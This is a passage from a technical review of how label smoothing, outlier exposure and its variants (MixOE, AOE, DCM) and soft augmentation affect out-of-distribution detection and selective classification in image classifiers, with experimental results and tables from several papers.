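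If the network fitted its targets perfectly, its confidence would be 0.9 times the true probability plus 0.01, and the order of its predictions would be correct, so none of this would matter. The damage occurs only when the network fits its targets unevenly, giving some predictions far too much confidence and others too little. Xia and colleagues found a smaller effect on two simple tables of customer data, and suggest that networks fit such data more evenly.

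They also looked for signs of the effect in trained networks, using held-out images. Among predictions with the same softmax confidence, a 50-layer ResNet trained with label smoothing had higher top logits on its mistakes than on its correct answers. Without smoothing, the top logits were about the same for both groups. This fits the gradient argument, but that argument only compares single training steps from the same starting point and doesn't prove where a full training run will end. Xia and colleagues present the argument as a potential explanation.

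### Results on ImageNet and street scenes

To isolate the effect of smoothing, Xia and colleagues changed only α between training runs and avoided techniques that blend images and their labels. They trained a 50-layer ResNet and a small vision transformer on ImageNet and tested them on 40,000 held-out photographs. For Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, they used a segmentation network, which classifies every pixel, and sampled 5,000 pixels from each of 400 test images.

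When the networks had to answer every time, smoothing slightly reduced the error rate. As coverage (the share of inputs a network answers) fell, the smoothed networks came to have higher error rates than the ordinary ones, and more smoothing made the difference larger. The difference was largest among the most confident predictions. With the threshold set to allow only 1% error on ImageNet, every smoothed network had a coverage close to zero.

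In one street scene, both the ordinary and the smoothed network labelled part of a pavement as road. Those pixels were among the ordinary network's uncertain ones, but the smoothed network was extremely confident about them. Xia and colleagues found that smoothing also worsened the ranking of predictions by confidence on CIFAR-100 and on film reviews, with different kinds of network. Using entropy instead of confidence made little difference.

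They then added a covariate shift by mixing the 40,000 photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same thousand classes. Each network accepted the tenth of the combined set on which it was most confident, about 9,090 pictures.

| Network and smoothing | Photographs accepted | Error rate on them | Sketches accepted | Error rate on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, none | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
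| ResNet, 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| ResNet, 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| ResNet, 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |
| Transformer, none | 8,529 | 1.1% | 559 | 6.3% |
| Transformer, 0.3 | 7,618 | 3.3% | 1,470 | 20.0% |

With α = 0.3, the ResNet accepted about twice as many sketches as without smoothing and made almost nine times as many mistakes on them (647 instead of 74). Its total error rate on accepted pictures rose from 1.8% to 10.0%, even though smoothing improved its accuracy on the combined set. The transformer showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

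These mistakes involve known classes, so they don't measure how well the networks would reject a serin. They do show that smoothing can make confidence less sensitive to distance in a way that matters for ranking. The target limits confidence, but a smoothed network can reach that limit both on sketches it misclassifies and on photographs it classifies correctly.

### Repairing the ranking with logit normalisation

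The information that smoothing removes from the confidence is partly still in the logits, because mistakes tend to have higher top logits than right answers with the same confidence. Logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva proposed in 2024, uses this information without retraining. It first subtracts the average logit from all the logits, then replaces softmax confidence with

score = top logit / (Σ_k |z_k|^p)^(1/p)

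where z_k is now the centred logit of class k. Xia and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 8 for the power p and chose the one that worked best for selective classification on validation data.

Two pictures in a ten-class task can have nearly equal confidences but different normalised scores. Suppose the first has centred logits of 6 and 2 for its two leading classes and −1 for each of the other eight, while the second has 8 and 4, and −1.5 for each of the rest. In both, the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by 4, and the confidences are 0.975 and 0.981. With p = 2, the normalised scores are 0.87 and 0.81, so the second picture now ranks below the first because its logits are larger overall. In a smoothed network, this usually corrects the ranking, since a high top logit at a given confidence is a sign of a mistake.

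Normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones in selective classification on both ImageNet and Cityscapes. It left their predicted classes unchanged, so they kept their better accuracy. Normalisation hardly affected networks trained on ordinary labels, whose top logits add little information about mistakes once confidence is known. In one street scene, a large block of misclassified pixels remained near the top of the ranking after normalisation, but the ordinary network was confident about them too.

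The normalised score is not a probability, so it can't be calibrated as it stands. A system that needs both calibrated confidence and good rejection decisions could report softmax confidence to users and use the normalised score to decide what to reject. Xia and colleagues tested the normalised score only on separating right from wrong predictions for known classes. They leave the effect of smoothing on dedicated OOD detection scores to future work.

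### A version of smoothing designed for detection

Other researchers have tried to keep the benefits of smoothing without the damage to detection. *Adaptive Label Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts by separating two effects of a smoothed label, which sets a fixed target below 1 for the true class and gives all the wrong classes the same small target. The paper attributes the loss in detection to the first effect and the gain in accuracy to the second. A network that has to treat all the wrong classes alike must learn features that identify the true class, and gets no benefit from features that only suggest one wrong class over another.

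Their method therefore keeps the ordinary loss for the true class and adds a penalty for unequal probabilities among the others:

adaptive loss = ordinary loss + λ × standard deviation of the probabilities outside the top class

If the finch network gives a goldfinch photograph probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the last two have a standard deviation of 0.03, so with λ = 5 the penalty is 0.15. An output of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has no penalty, and neither does 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so the penalty doesn't limit how confident the network can be in its top class. In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues applied the penalty only to training pictures that the network classified correctly, because when the network is wrong, the true class is among those whose probabilities the penalty would push towards equality.

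They built five tests from small-image datasets. In the CIFAR-10 test, the network learned six of the ten classes, and the other four served as unknowns. The table gives averages over the five tests for several detection scores. The maximum logit is the largest logit, the energy score combines all the logits into one number, and GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients. OSCR is similar to AUROC, but it counts accepting a known picture as a success only if the network also classifies it correctly.

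| Detection score | FPR95: ordinary | FPR95: smoothing 0.1 | FPR95: adaptive | OSCR: ordinary | OSCR: smoothing 0.1 | OSCR: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 38.8% | 38.9% | 36.0% | 89.7% | 85.5% | 90.1% |
| Maximum logit | 30.0% | 38.7% | 29.3% | 90.5% | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| Energy | 29.8% | 38.6% | 29.4% | 90.5% | 84.4% | 90.8% |
| GradNorm | 43.5% | 38.5% | 39.9% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

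In the ordinary networks, the maximum logit and the energy score work much better than confidence. Smoothing removes almost all of that advantage. This agrees with Xia's result that smoothing lowers logits more on reliable predictions, since such a change directly affects a score based on the logits.

Lee and Cheon's finding that smoothing always worsens detection doesn't hold for every score, dataset and measure. With GradNorm, smoothing improved both FPR95 and OSCR. On house numbers, it reduced the FPR95 of plain confidence from 29.1% to 20.4%, although OSCR fell from 94.0% to 92.7%. With shorter training and milder changes to the training images, smoothing lowered the average AUROC of confidence from 87.1% to 86.4% but also reduced FPR95 from 55.9% to 52.6%, so it helped at one threshold but hurt on average over all of them.

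Compared with ordinary training, adaptive smoothing lowered FPR95 by 3.6 points with GradNorm, 2.8 points with plain confidence and only 0.7 points with the maximum logit. The best λ also depends on the score. Raising λ from 5 to 20 lowered FPR95 further with confidence, to 34.0%, but raised it with the maximum logit to 32.4%, worse than with ordinary training. In a separate test on photographs of diseased rice leaves, smoothing lowered the AUROC of confidence from 92.4% to 81.2%, while the adaptive version reached 92.5%.

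Xu and colleagues attribute the damage from ordinary smoothing to its smaller range of confidences and logits, which makes known and unknown inputs overlap more. But a smaller range alone wouldn't change the order of the scores, so it can't be the whole cause. Adaptive smoothing lets the network raise its confidence towards 1 again, so it may lose the calibration benefit for which many people use smoothing, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure calibration.

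### Detectors that measure distance

Müller and his co-authors found that smoothing also packs the hidden-layer features of training examples from the same class into tight clusters. This could help a detector that measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples, rather than using the classifier's output.

Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built such a detector in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In each of several layers, it measures the distance from a new input to the nearest training example and divides that distance by the typical distance for training examples in that layer. It then averages these ratios across the layers and treats an input with a high average as unfamiliar.

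The detector benefits if smoothing draws known inputs together proportionally more than it draws unknown inputs towards them. Suppose a known bird lies at a distance of 1 from its nearest training example and an unknown bird at a distance of 2. If smoothing reduces these distances to 0.4 and 1.4, their ratio rises from 2 to 3.5. Bahri and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised contraction. Their proof assumes the unequal contraction, so experiments are needed to test whether it happens in a real network.

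In their experiments, smoothing of 0.1 improved the detector in most pairings of datasets. The table gives the AUROC for some of them.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 85.5% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.3% | 59.8% |
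| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Handwritten digits | EMNIST, another collection of handwritten digits | 96.6% | 95.0% |

More smoothing generally helped up to a point and then hurt. The networks were small, with three layers for the digits and clothing and a LeNet for the colour images. The second-to-last CIFAR-10 result is barely above chance and the last is well below it, so they are weak evidence of how smoothing would affect a strong classifier on near-OOD inputs.

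Tight clusters don't guarantee good detection either. Xu and colleagues saw them in their smoothed networks, yet detection usually got worse. They suspect that features of unknown pictures also fall inside the clusters of known classes. If the features of an unknown serin fall among those of known siskins, tightening the siskin cluster won't separate them. Pearce and colleagues measured this overlap in ordinary networks.

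*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a more recent comparison, tested far more detectors but did not isolate smoothing. It ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same 50-layer ResNet, all trained on ImageNet with different methods. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original training method, then declined slightly as newer methods raised accuracy further. The combination of training method and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, much more than either did alone.

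Training methods with strong regularisation, including some that blend images and their labels, narrowed the distribution of top logits and made those of known and unknown inputs overlap more. Detection performance fell most for detectors that depend on the output or on particular activation patterns. Detectors based on distances between features, or on statistics from many layers, were comparatively stable. These training methods often include label smoothing, but the comparison can't show how much of the decline it causes.

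Krumpl and colleagues also separated the known test pictures by whether the network had classified them correctly. Plain confidence distinguished correctly classified pictures from unknown ones with an average AUROC of 90.7%, but only 67.7% for misclassified pictures. A nearest-neighbour detector scored 89.1% and 84.0%. GRAM, which compares statistics of the activations in many layers with those from training, scored 89.7% on both. Confidence therefore works as a detector largely because it is high on right answers, and Xia's results show that smoothing weakens the link between confidence and correctness. For networks trained with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or testing each candidate separately on the network in question.

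## Training with outliers: uniform targets and gradually softened targets

Label smoothing softens the targets of pictures from the known classes. Outlier exposure (OE) keeps those targets unchanged and adds outliers, inputs from outside the known classes, to the training data with a uniform target. Mixture outlier exposure (MixOE) blends known pictures with outliers and lowers the target confidence as the outlier's share grows. MixOE clearly outperforms OE in its developers' tests but does worse than OE on a standard benchmark, and no published experiment shows that the gradual target causes the difference.

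### Outlier exposure

OE minimises the sum of two averages:

OE loss = loss on known inputs against their labels + β × loss on outliers against the uniform distribution

The weight β sets how much the outliers count. For a single outlier, the second loss is −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k. If the finch network gives a parked car probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, this loss is 1.61. Its minimum is 1.10, when all three probabilities are equal. Each training step changes the logit of class k in proportion to 1/K − p_k, which is −0.47 for the car's highest logit and 0.23 for each of the other two, so the highest logit falls and the others rise.

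*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* takes networks that already classify well and trains them with this loss for a few more rounds, with β = 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The outliers for the small-image networks came from a collection of 80 million web images, excluding those also in CIFAR. OE raised the average AUROC of plain confidence from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100 and from 66.5% to 90.6% for a network that classifies scenes. With Wikipedia sentences as outliers, the average for a film-review classifier rose from 61.6% to 89.3%.

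The outliers used in training don't have to look like the inputs the network receives later, but they do have to be varied. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also learned to detect emojis and letters from street signs. When the outliers were images distorted with noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

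### The region that plain outliers leave uncovered

Training the finch network on photographs of aprons or bottles teaches it little about the serin. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) start from this problem in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (MixOE). They argue that OE controls confidence only in the region where its training outliers lie, and that unknown species lie mostly outside that region, close to the known species.

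Their evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps of a network's features. They froze an ordinary classifier and trained one extra layer, using only known pictures, to reduce its 2,048 features to two numbers. For a bird classifier, they then mapped four kinds of picture: known bird species, unknown bird species, the training outliers, and photographs of cars, aircraft and butterflies. The cars, aircraft and butterflies fell into a fairly compact area surrounded by the training outliers, although none of the outliers showed any of these subjects. The unknown bird species were spread much more widely, and many fell next to or inside the clusters of known species.

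These maps are consistent with the argument but don't prove it, because a layer trained only to separate known species may discard the information that distinguishes an unknown one. Some of the overlap could therefore come from the map. If the overlap is real, it is the problem that Pearce and colleagues measured in ordinary networks, and lower targets can help only if training also changes the features.

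### Blending known pictures with outliers

MixOE fills the gap with artificial pictures. It takes a known picture and an outlier, chooses a ratio λ between 0 and 1, and combines them:

blend = λ × known picture + (1 − λ) × outlier

target for class k = λ y_k + (1 − λ)/K

The linear version averages the two pictures pixel by pixel, and the cut version pastes a patch of one into the other. In both, the target confidence is λ + (1 − λ)/K, where λ is the known picture's share of the blend and K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the target is 0.73 for a blend that is 70% known picture, 0.37 for one that is 30% known picture, and 0.10 for a pure outlier. If λ were always 0, MixOE would be the same as OE.

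The formula is the mixture rule with a confidence of 1 for known inputs and λ in place of q, the probability that an input is in-distribution. But λ is the fraction of the picture that comes from a known class, which is a different quantity. Most people could still name the goldfinch in a picture that is 70% goldfinch and 30% car. If the network can too, a confidence of 0.73 greatly understates its accuracy on such blends. MixOE uses the blends as stand-ins for real unknown inputs, so its success depends on whether real unknowns, such as a serin, end up near the blends in the network's features.

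MixOE draws the mixing ratio λ for each blend from a beta distribution with parameter α. When α is 1, all ratios are equally likely, and when α is 2, ratios near one half are more likely. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues chose one of these two settings for each task and gave the loss on the blends five times the weight of the loss on ordinary known pictures.

### Tests on aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds

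To test detection of unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, they split the classes in four collections of specialised photographs. The networks learned 200 bird species (with 55 others kept as unknowns), 150 butterfly species (50 unknowns), 150 car models (46 unknowns) or 90 aircraft models (10 unknowns). They repeated each split three times with different random choices. As an easier test, they also gave each network pictures from the other three collections.

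All the networks were 50-layer ResNets that started from ImageNet weights and trained on the known classes for 90 rounds. Only the networks for OE, its variants and MixOE then trained for 10 more rounds with outliers. The outliers came from WebVision, a set of web photographs found by searching for the names of ImageNet classes. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues removed 491,000 pictures related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds so that the outliers would contain no information about the test. The ImageNet weights may still have contained some, since ImageNet has classes of these kinds, but every method started from the same weights.

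The table shows TNR95, the share of unknown pictures rejected, on unknown classes of the same kind, averaged over the three splits.

| Known classes | Plain confidence | OE | MixOE, linear | MixOE, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21.4% | 20.1% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| Cars | 56.1% | 52.5% | 63.0% | 68.9% |
| Butterflies | 32.8% | 31.0% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| Birds | 22.4% | 21.4% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

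MixOE improved detection rates by 4.3 to 12.8 points over plain confidence, while OE lowered them by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Even with MixOE the rates were low, and the better bird detector still accepted almost three quarters of the unknown birds. MixOE raised AUROC by only 0.9 to 3.3 points.

Results also varied between splits, and in one aircraft split linear blending did worse than plain confidence (16.5% against 18.5%). With about 330 unknown aircraft pictures per split, the sampling uncertainty is about two points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The gains for cars are far too large to be explained by chance.

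OE rejected 93% to 100% of pictures from the other collections, compared with 69% to 88% for plain confidence. The cut version of MixOE did about as well as OE on three of the four tasks but worse on birds, at 91.9% against 98.0%.

A variant of OE that trains on the hardest outliers in the collection did no better on unknown classes of the same kind. It lowered TNR95 by 3.1 points for aircraft, 4.9 for cars, 1.0 for butterflies and 2.3 for birds. This supports the argument about coverage, because choosing outliers more carefully can't help much if none in the collection are close to the unknown classes.

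MixOE also raised the classifiers' accuracy, by an average of 0.9 points with linear blending and 1.1 points with cut blending, while OE lowered it by 0.3 points. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that blends made mostly of a known picture act as extra training examples. These would be useful for the bird network, which was trained on only about 37 photographs per species.

### Blended inputs or graded targets?

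MixOE changes both the training images and their targets. Two further experiments examine parts of the method, but neither separates the effect of changing the images from the effect of changing the targets.

The first replaced the outlier in each blend with a second picture of a known class, so a mix of goldfinch and siskin gets a target split between the two species. Without any outliers, training on these blends improved TNR95 on unknown classes of the same kind by 1.9 to 9.1 points, which is between a third and about 70% of MixOE's improvement, depending on the task and the type of blending. On pictures from the other collections, blending known pictures mostly made detection worse, by up to 12.2 points. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the targets, which always give one of the two known classes at least half the probability, so the network never learns to give a confidence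 below 0.5.

In the second experiment, the network trained on blends of known pictures and on plain outliers with uniform targets at the same time. Accuracy fell by as much as 10 points, and TNR95 on unknown classes of the same kind fell to as much as 20 points below that of plain confidence. Some outliers had nearly the same features as some of the blends, so the network had to give a confidence of at least 0.5 to those blends and a uniform output to outliers it could hardly tell apart from them.

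Both results show that inputs and targets have to match, and the first shows that blending alone helps considerably. To isolate the effect of gradually lowering the target confidence, an experiment would have to keep MixOE's blends and change only their targets, for example by giving every blend the same confidence of 0.5. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues don't report such an experiment. Comparing MixOE with OE doesn't isolate the effect either, because OE also used different inputs, twice as many outliers per training step and a fifth of the weight on them.

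The MixOE paper says that the graded targets lead to better calibration over a wider range of confidence levels, but it doesn't measure calibration. Its plots of the confidence distribution show that MixOE lowered confidence on unknown species. For known species, the paper reports accuracy but not ECE.

### The reversal on a standard benchmark

The ranking changes completely in Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD benchmark. Zhang is also the first author of MixOE, which makes a careless implementation of MixOE less likely. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same protocol, and its results appear in the table's ImageNet-200 rows, which are for a network with 200 of ImageNet's classes. All figures are AUROCs.

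| Known classes | Unknown inputs | Plain confidence | OE | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.0% | 94.8% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.7% | 96.0% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.3% | 88.3% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 77.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 83.3% | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 90.1% | 88.2% | 88.4% |

OE beats MixOE on near-OOD inputs, where MixOE should have its advantage, by 6 points on CIFAR-10, 7 on CIFAR-100 and 2 on ImageNet-200. On ImageNet-200, MixOE also has a worse near-OOD FPR95 (57.95%) than plain confidence (54.82%). MixOE did not make these classifiers more accurate either, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy dropped from 77.3% to 75.1%.

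On CIFAR, these gaps are much larger than the differences between repeated runs, so they are not due to chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that the training outliers for CIFAR resemble Tiny ImageNet, which is half of the near-OOD test. This resemblance may partly explain the gaps. Wan and colleagues report results for individual datasets, which can be used to check this.

| Known classes | Unknown pictures | OE | MixOE |
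|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 99.1% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 99.9% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 78.2% |

Most of OE's lead comes from Tiny ImageNet. For the CIFAR-100 network, the entire lead does, and MixOE is slightly ahead when that network is tested on CIFAR-10 pictures. This test is also the closest to the one with unknown birds, because CIFAR-100 includes leopards and pickup trucks, which are closely related to CIFAR-10's cats and trucks, and the benchmark removes classes related to CIFAR from the training outliers. The pattern suggests that OE does better when the training outliers include images like the test inputs, and that MixOE may do better when they don't.

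That can't be the full explanation, because OE also leads by 3 points when a CIFAR-10 network is tested on CIFAR-100 pictures. MixOE also trains on outliers that resemble Tiny ImageNet but benefits far less from them. One possible reason is dilution. If all ratios are equally likely, only one blend in ten is at least 90% outlier, so MixOE rarely trains on anything like the pictures it has to reject. Yet dilution did little harm in the tests with aircraft and cars, where MixOE rejected nearly all pictures from other collections.

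The specialised tests also used a 50-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet and detailed photographs, while the CIFAR tests used an 18-layer network and 32 × 32 pixel images. Blending may work better when the network already has good features for both of the images being blended. This is a guess, since nobody has run MixOE on the same task with and without pre-training.

### Outlier targets that keep similarities between classes

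MixOE softens the target according to how much of an outlier a picture contains, while Wan and colleagues' Adaptive Confidence OE (AOE) softens it according to what the network already predicts. They object to uniform targets because a school bus is more like a truck than a cat, and a uniform target trains the network to ignore this. They call the result over-softening.

AOE divides the network's own logits for an outlier by a temperature T above 1 and uses the resulting probabilities as the target. Suppose a network for trucks, cats and dogs gives a school bus logits of 3, 1 and 0, or probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With T = 2, the target is 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Training on this target should lower the network's confidence in "truck" but keep it the most likely class. In Wan and colleagues' examples, the target for a school bus keeps a relatively high probability for "truck", while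 the target for an apron, which resembles none of the known classes, is almost uniform.

The network learns the temperature, T, during training, and AOE discards it afterwards. One part of the loss pulls the softened prediction towards uniform, which favours a high T, and another pulls the network's output towards the softened prediction. In runs with different starting values, T settled between 1.5 and 2 and then drifted lower. Wan and colleagues found that updating T and the network's weights together usually worked better than updating them in turn.

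Their theoretical case is weaker than their experiments. They define separation as the average confidence on known inputs minus the average confidence on unknown ones. For any given confidence on known inputs, separation is greatest when every unknown input gets exactly 1/K. They derive an upper bound on separation and interpret one of its terms as the harm from flattening the outputs for unknown inputs too much. But that term is proportional to the variance of the logit gaps on unknown inputs, which is zero when all the outputs are uniform, so the bound is consistent with uniform outputs being best. If uniform targets do harm, it must be because training on some outliers affects the features for other inputs, which the bound doesn't cover.

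AOE also pushes outputs towards uniform, but more gently than OE. With T above 1, the target is always flatter than the current prediction, so training indefinitely on the same outlier would still end at 1/K for every class. When an output is already nearly flat, the push is 1 − 1/T times as strong as in OE, or between a third and a half as strong for the temperatures that the networks learned. OE with a smaller weight on its outliers would be a natural comparison, but Wan and colleagues don't report one.

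They do report what happens when the outlier targets carry no information. In one run, every outlier got a random class as its label, and in another, a random set of probabilities. The table shows FPR95, so lower is better. (Wan and colleagues define it with ID inputs as positive.)

| Known classes | Unknown inputs | OE | Random class | Random probabilities | AOE, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
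| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 19.8% | 20.5% | 19.2% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 13.1% | 15.5% | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 30.7% | 31.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 54.8% | 51.2% | 50.2% | 46.1% |

Random targets come close to OE, and random probabilities do better than OE in three of the four rows. If each of the K classes is equally likely to be an outlier's label, the average loss is (1/K) Σ_k (−log p_k), which is exactly OE's loss. Random labels are therefore uniform targets with added noise, and the noise seems to do no harm.

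The difference between the last two columns therefore shows the value of keeping real similarities between classes. It is 0.3 points for near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100 and larger in the other rows. The largest difference is 4 points, for far-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100, but the results for random probabilities in that row also varied by about 4 points between runs.

AOE's largest gain over OE, the drop in far-OOD FPR95 from 54.8% to 46.1%, comes mostly from one dataset. FPR95 on house numbers fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, while the other three far-OOD datasets improved by 1.6 to 3.8 points. House numbers have little in common with any CIFAR-100 class, so it isn't obvious why preserving similarities should help most there. The gain was also smaller with a wide residual network, where OE already had a far-OOD FPR95 of 36.3% and AOE lowered it only to 35.0%.

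On ImageNet-200, joint training lowered FPR95 by 1.7 points for near-OOD inputs and 2.1 points for far-OOD inputs. The gains in the abstract are slightly larger for some tests because they come from whichever of the two training schemes did better on each test. Adding AOE to MixOE also improves detection, for example lowering FPR95 from 57.95% to 54.8% on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200, though that is still worse than OE alone. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE helps less when the training outliers are far from every known class, because its targets are then close to uniform. Like MixOE's developers, they measured detection and accuracy but not calibration.

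### Blending logits instead of pictures

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep MixOE's graded targets but run the known picture and the outlier through the network separately and mix their logits instead of the inputs. An optional loss penalises any difference between these mixed logits and the logits for the mixed picture, so that the network's output changes steadily as the mix shifts from one picture to the other.

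Shinohara and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.3% for ordinary MixOE on birds, where the original experiments gave 78% to 81%. The two sets of results almost certainly come from different tests. Every bird accuracy that Shinohara and colleagues report is a whole number of correct answers out of 800, and their aircraft and butterfly accuracies fit 576 and 768 pictures. The validation sets in MixOE's first split contain 809, 604 and 798 pictures, which become 800, 576 and 768 when only full batches of 32 are kept. The test sets are several times larger. MixOE's validation data for unknown inputs consisted of leftover web outliers, not unknown species, so Shinohara and colleagues may have measured the much easier task of recognising those outliers.

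Results within the same table can still be usefully compared. When all ratios were equally likely, mixing logits without the extra loss did worse than MixOE on all three collections. Adding the extra loss to ordinary MixOE raised the AUROC on birds from 99.3% to 99.8%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 79.6%. Making the transition from known to unknown smoother can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on the known classes.

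### Learning from unlabelled inputs

With all these methods, developers have to guess which outliers will matter. But a system already in use receives real inputs, including some of the unknown ones it needs to detect. In Data-Driven Confidence Minimization (DCM), developers collect these inputs without labelling them, so known and unknown ones are mixed together, and train the network towards a uniform output on all of them. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) shows why the known inputs don't have to be removed first.

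The loss is the same as OE's, with a weight of 0.5 on the unlabelled inputs. Siskins have the target "siskin" in the labelled data and a uniform target in the unlabelled data, so the network learns a weighted average of the two. Serins appear only in the unlabelled data, so their only target is uniform. Suppose there are ten known classes and half of the unlabelled inputs are known. The uniform target then has a quarter of the weight of the true label on a typical known input, and the ideal confidence is 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82. On an unknown input that looks like no known one, the ideal confidence is 0.10.

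This is the mixture rule again, derived the same way Bitterwolf and colleagues derived it. It also changes the comparison between uniform and graded targets, because uniform targets already produce intermediate confidence where known and unknown inputs overlap. The level depends on how common each kind of input is. MixOE sets this level by formula because it has no examples from the region in between. DCM learns it from the data, but the result is not calibrated, since 0.82 is too low for a known input that the network always classifies correctly. Choi and colleagues prove that the ideal confidence under their loss never exceeds the true confidence, and they accept the underconfidence in exchange for a cautious system.

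With 5,000 unlabelled inputs, DCM outperformed OE on four common OOD datasets. Its average AUROC was 99.2% against OE's 81.1% for networks trained on CIFAR-100, and 99.6% against 98.5% for those trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison favours DCM because it was trained on other images from the same OOD datasets, while OE was trained on unrelated ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was lower with DCM, at 71.2%, than for the ordinary network (73.9%) or with OE (75.7%).

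Choi and colleagues use a second version of DCM for pictures of known classes that the network is likely to get wrong. This version gives a uniform target to the validation pictures that the network misclassified and adds the correctly classified ones to the ordinary training data. They tested it on tissue slides from hospitals that had supplied no training data. When the network answered only for the 90% of slides on which it was most confident, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 82.5%. Simply training on the extra labelled slides gave 75.4%. On new pictures from the same source as the CIFAR-10 training data, DCM was slightly worse than the ordinary network (98.0% against 98.4%).

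The most informative test of the argument about coverage used half the classes of a dataset as known and the other half as unknown. DCM's unlabelled pictures then include the classes it has to detect, so they give better coverage than any blend can. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of confidence rose from 75.7% to 81.2%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 75.4% to 74.3%, and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 71.8%. Outliers from the right region are evidently not enough when the network can't tell them from the known classes, and a softer target can't help in that case either.

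## Softened targets without an outlier dataset

Developers can also lower a network's confidence without collecting outliers. They soften the target for each picture of a known class according to what they know about that picture, such as whether a crop removed most of the bird or people disagreed about its name. Fixed label smoothing instead softens every target by the same amount. Because the network trains only on known classes, any lower confidence on the serin has to carry over from what it learned about the other finches.

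### Targets that depend on how much a picture has changed

Image classifiers usually train on randomly shifted or cropped copies of their pictures, with the labels unchanged. If a crop cuts off nearly all of a goldfinch, the target is still 1 for "goldfinch". Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, lower the target as less of the picture remains visible:

target for the true class = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − v)²

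Here v is the visible share and K is the number of classes. The other classes share the remaining probability equally. The square gives the curve roughly the shape of human performance. In a five-class test, people stayed accurate until about half of an object was hidden, then their accuracy fell quickly to chance.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, apply a similar idea to adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes chosen to make the network confident in a wrong class:

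target for class k = λ y_k + (1 − λ)/K, with λ = (1 − d/ε)¹⁰

Here d is the largest change to any pixel value, and ε is the largest change allowed in training. Both formulas are versions of the mixture rule. The first sets q, the probability that an input is in-distribution, to 1 − (1 − v)², and the second sets it to λ. The table gives the target confidence for ten classes. "Alteration" means the hidden share of the picture for Soft Augmentation and d/ε for adversarial training.

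| Alteration | Soft Augmentation | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The Soft Augmentation target roughly estimates how recognisable the picture still is. The adversarial target is much lower than such an estimate would be. For colour images, Stutz and colleagues set ε to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an alteration of 0.10ε changes each pixel by less than one of the usual 256 brightness levels. Nobody could see this change, but it lowers the target to 0.41. The low targets are meant to make the network reject manipulated pictures and to keep its output close to uniform beyond ε as well.

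Unlike the MixOE experiments, the Soft Augmentation experiments separate the effect of the targets from that of the altered pictures. An 18-layer ResNet had an error rate of 20.8% on CIFAR-100 with standard crops. Drawing the crops from a wider, bell-shaped distribution lowered the error by about 0.4 points with ordinary labels and by about 2 points with softened ones. Softening the labels and also giving heavily cropped pictures less weight in the loss lowered it by 2.5 points. Label smoothing alone lowered it by 1.3 points.

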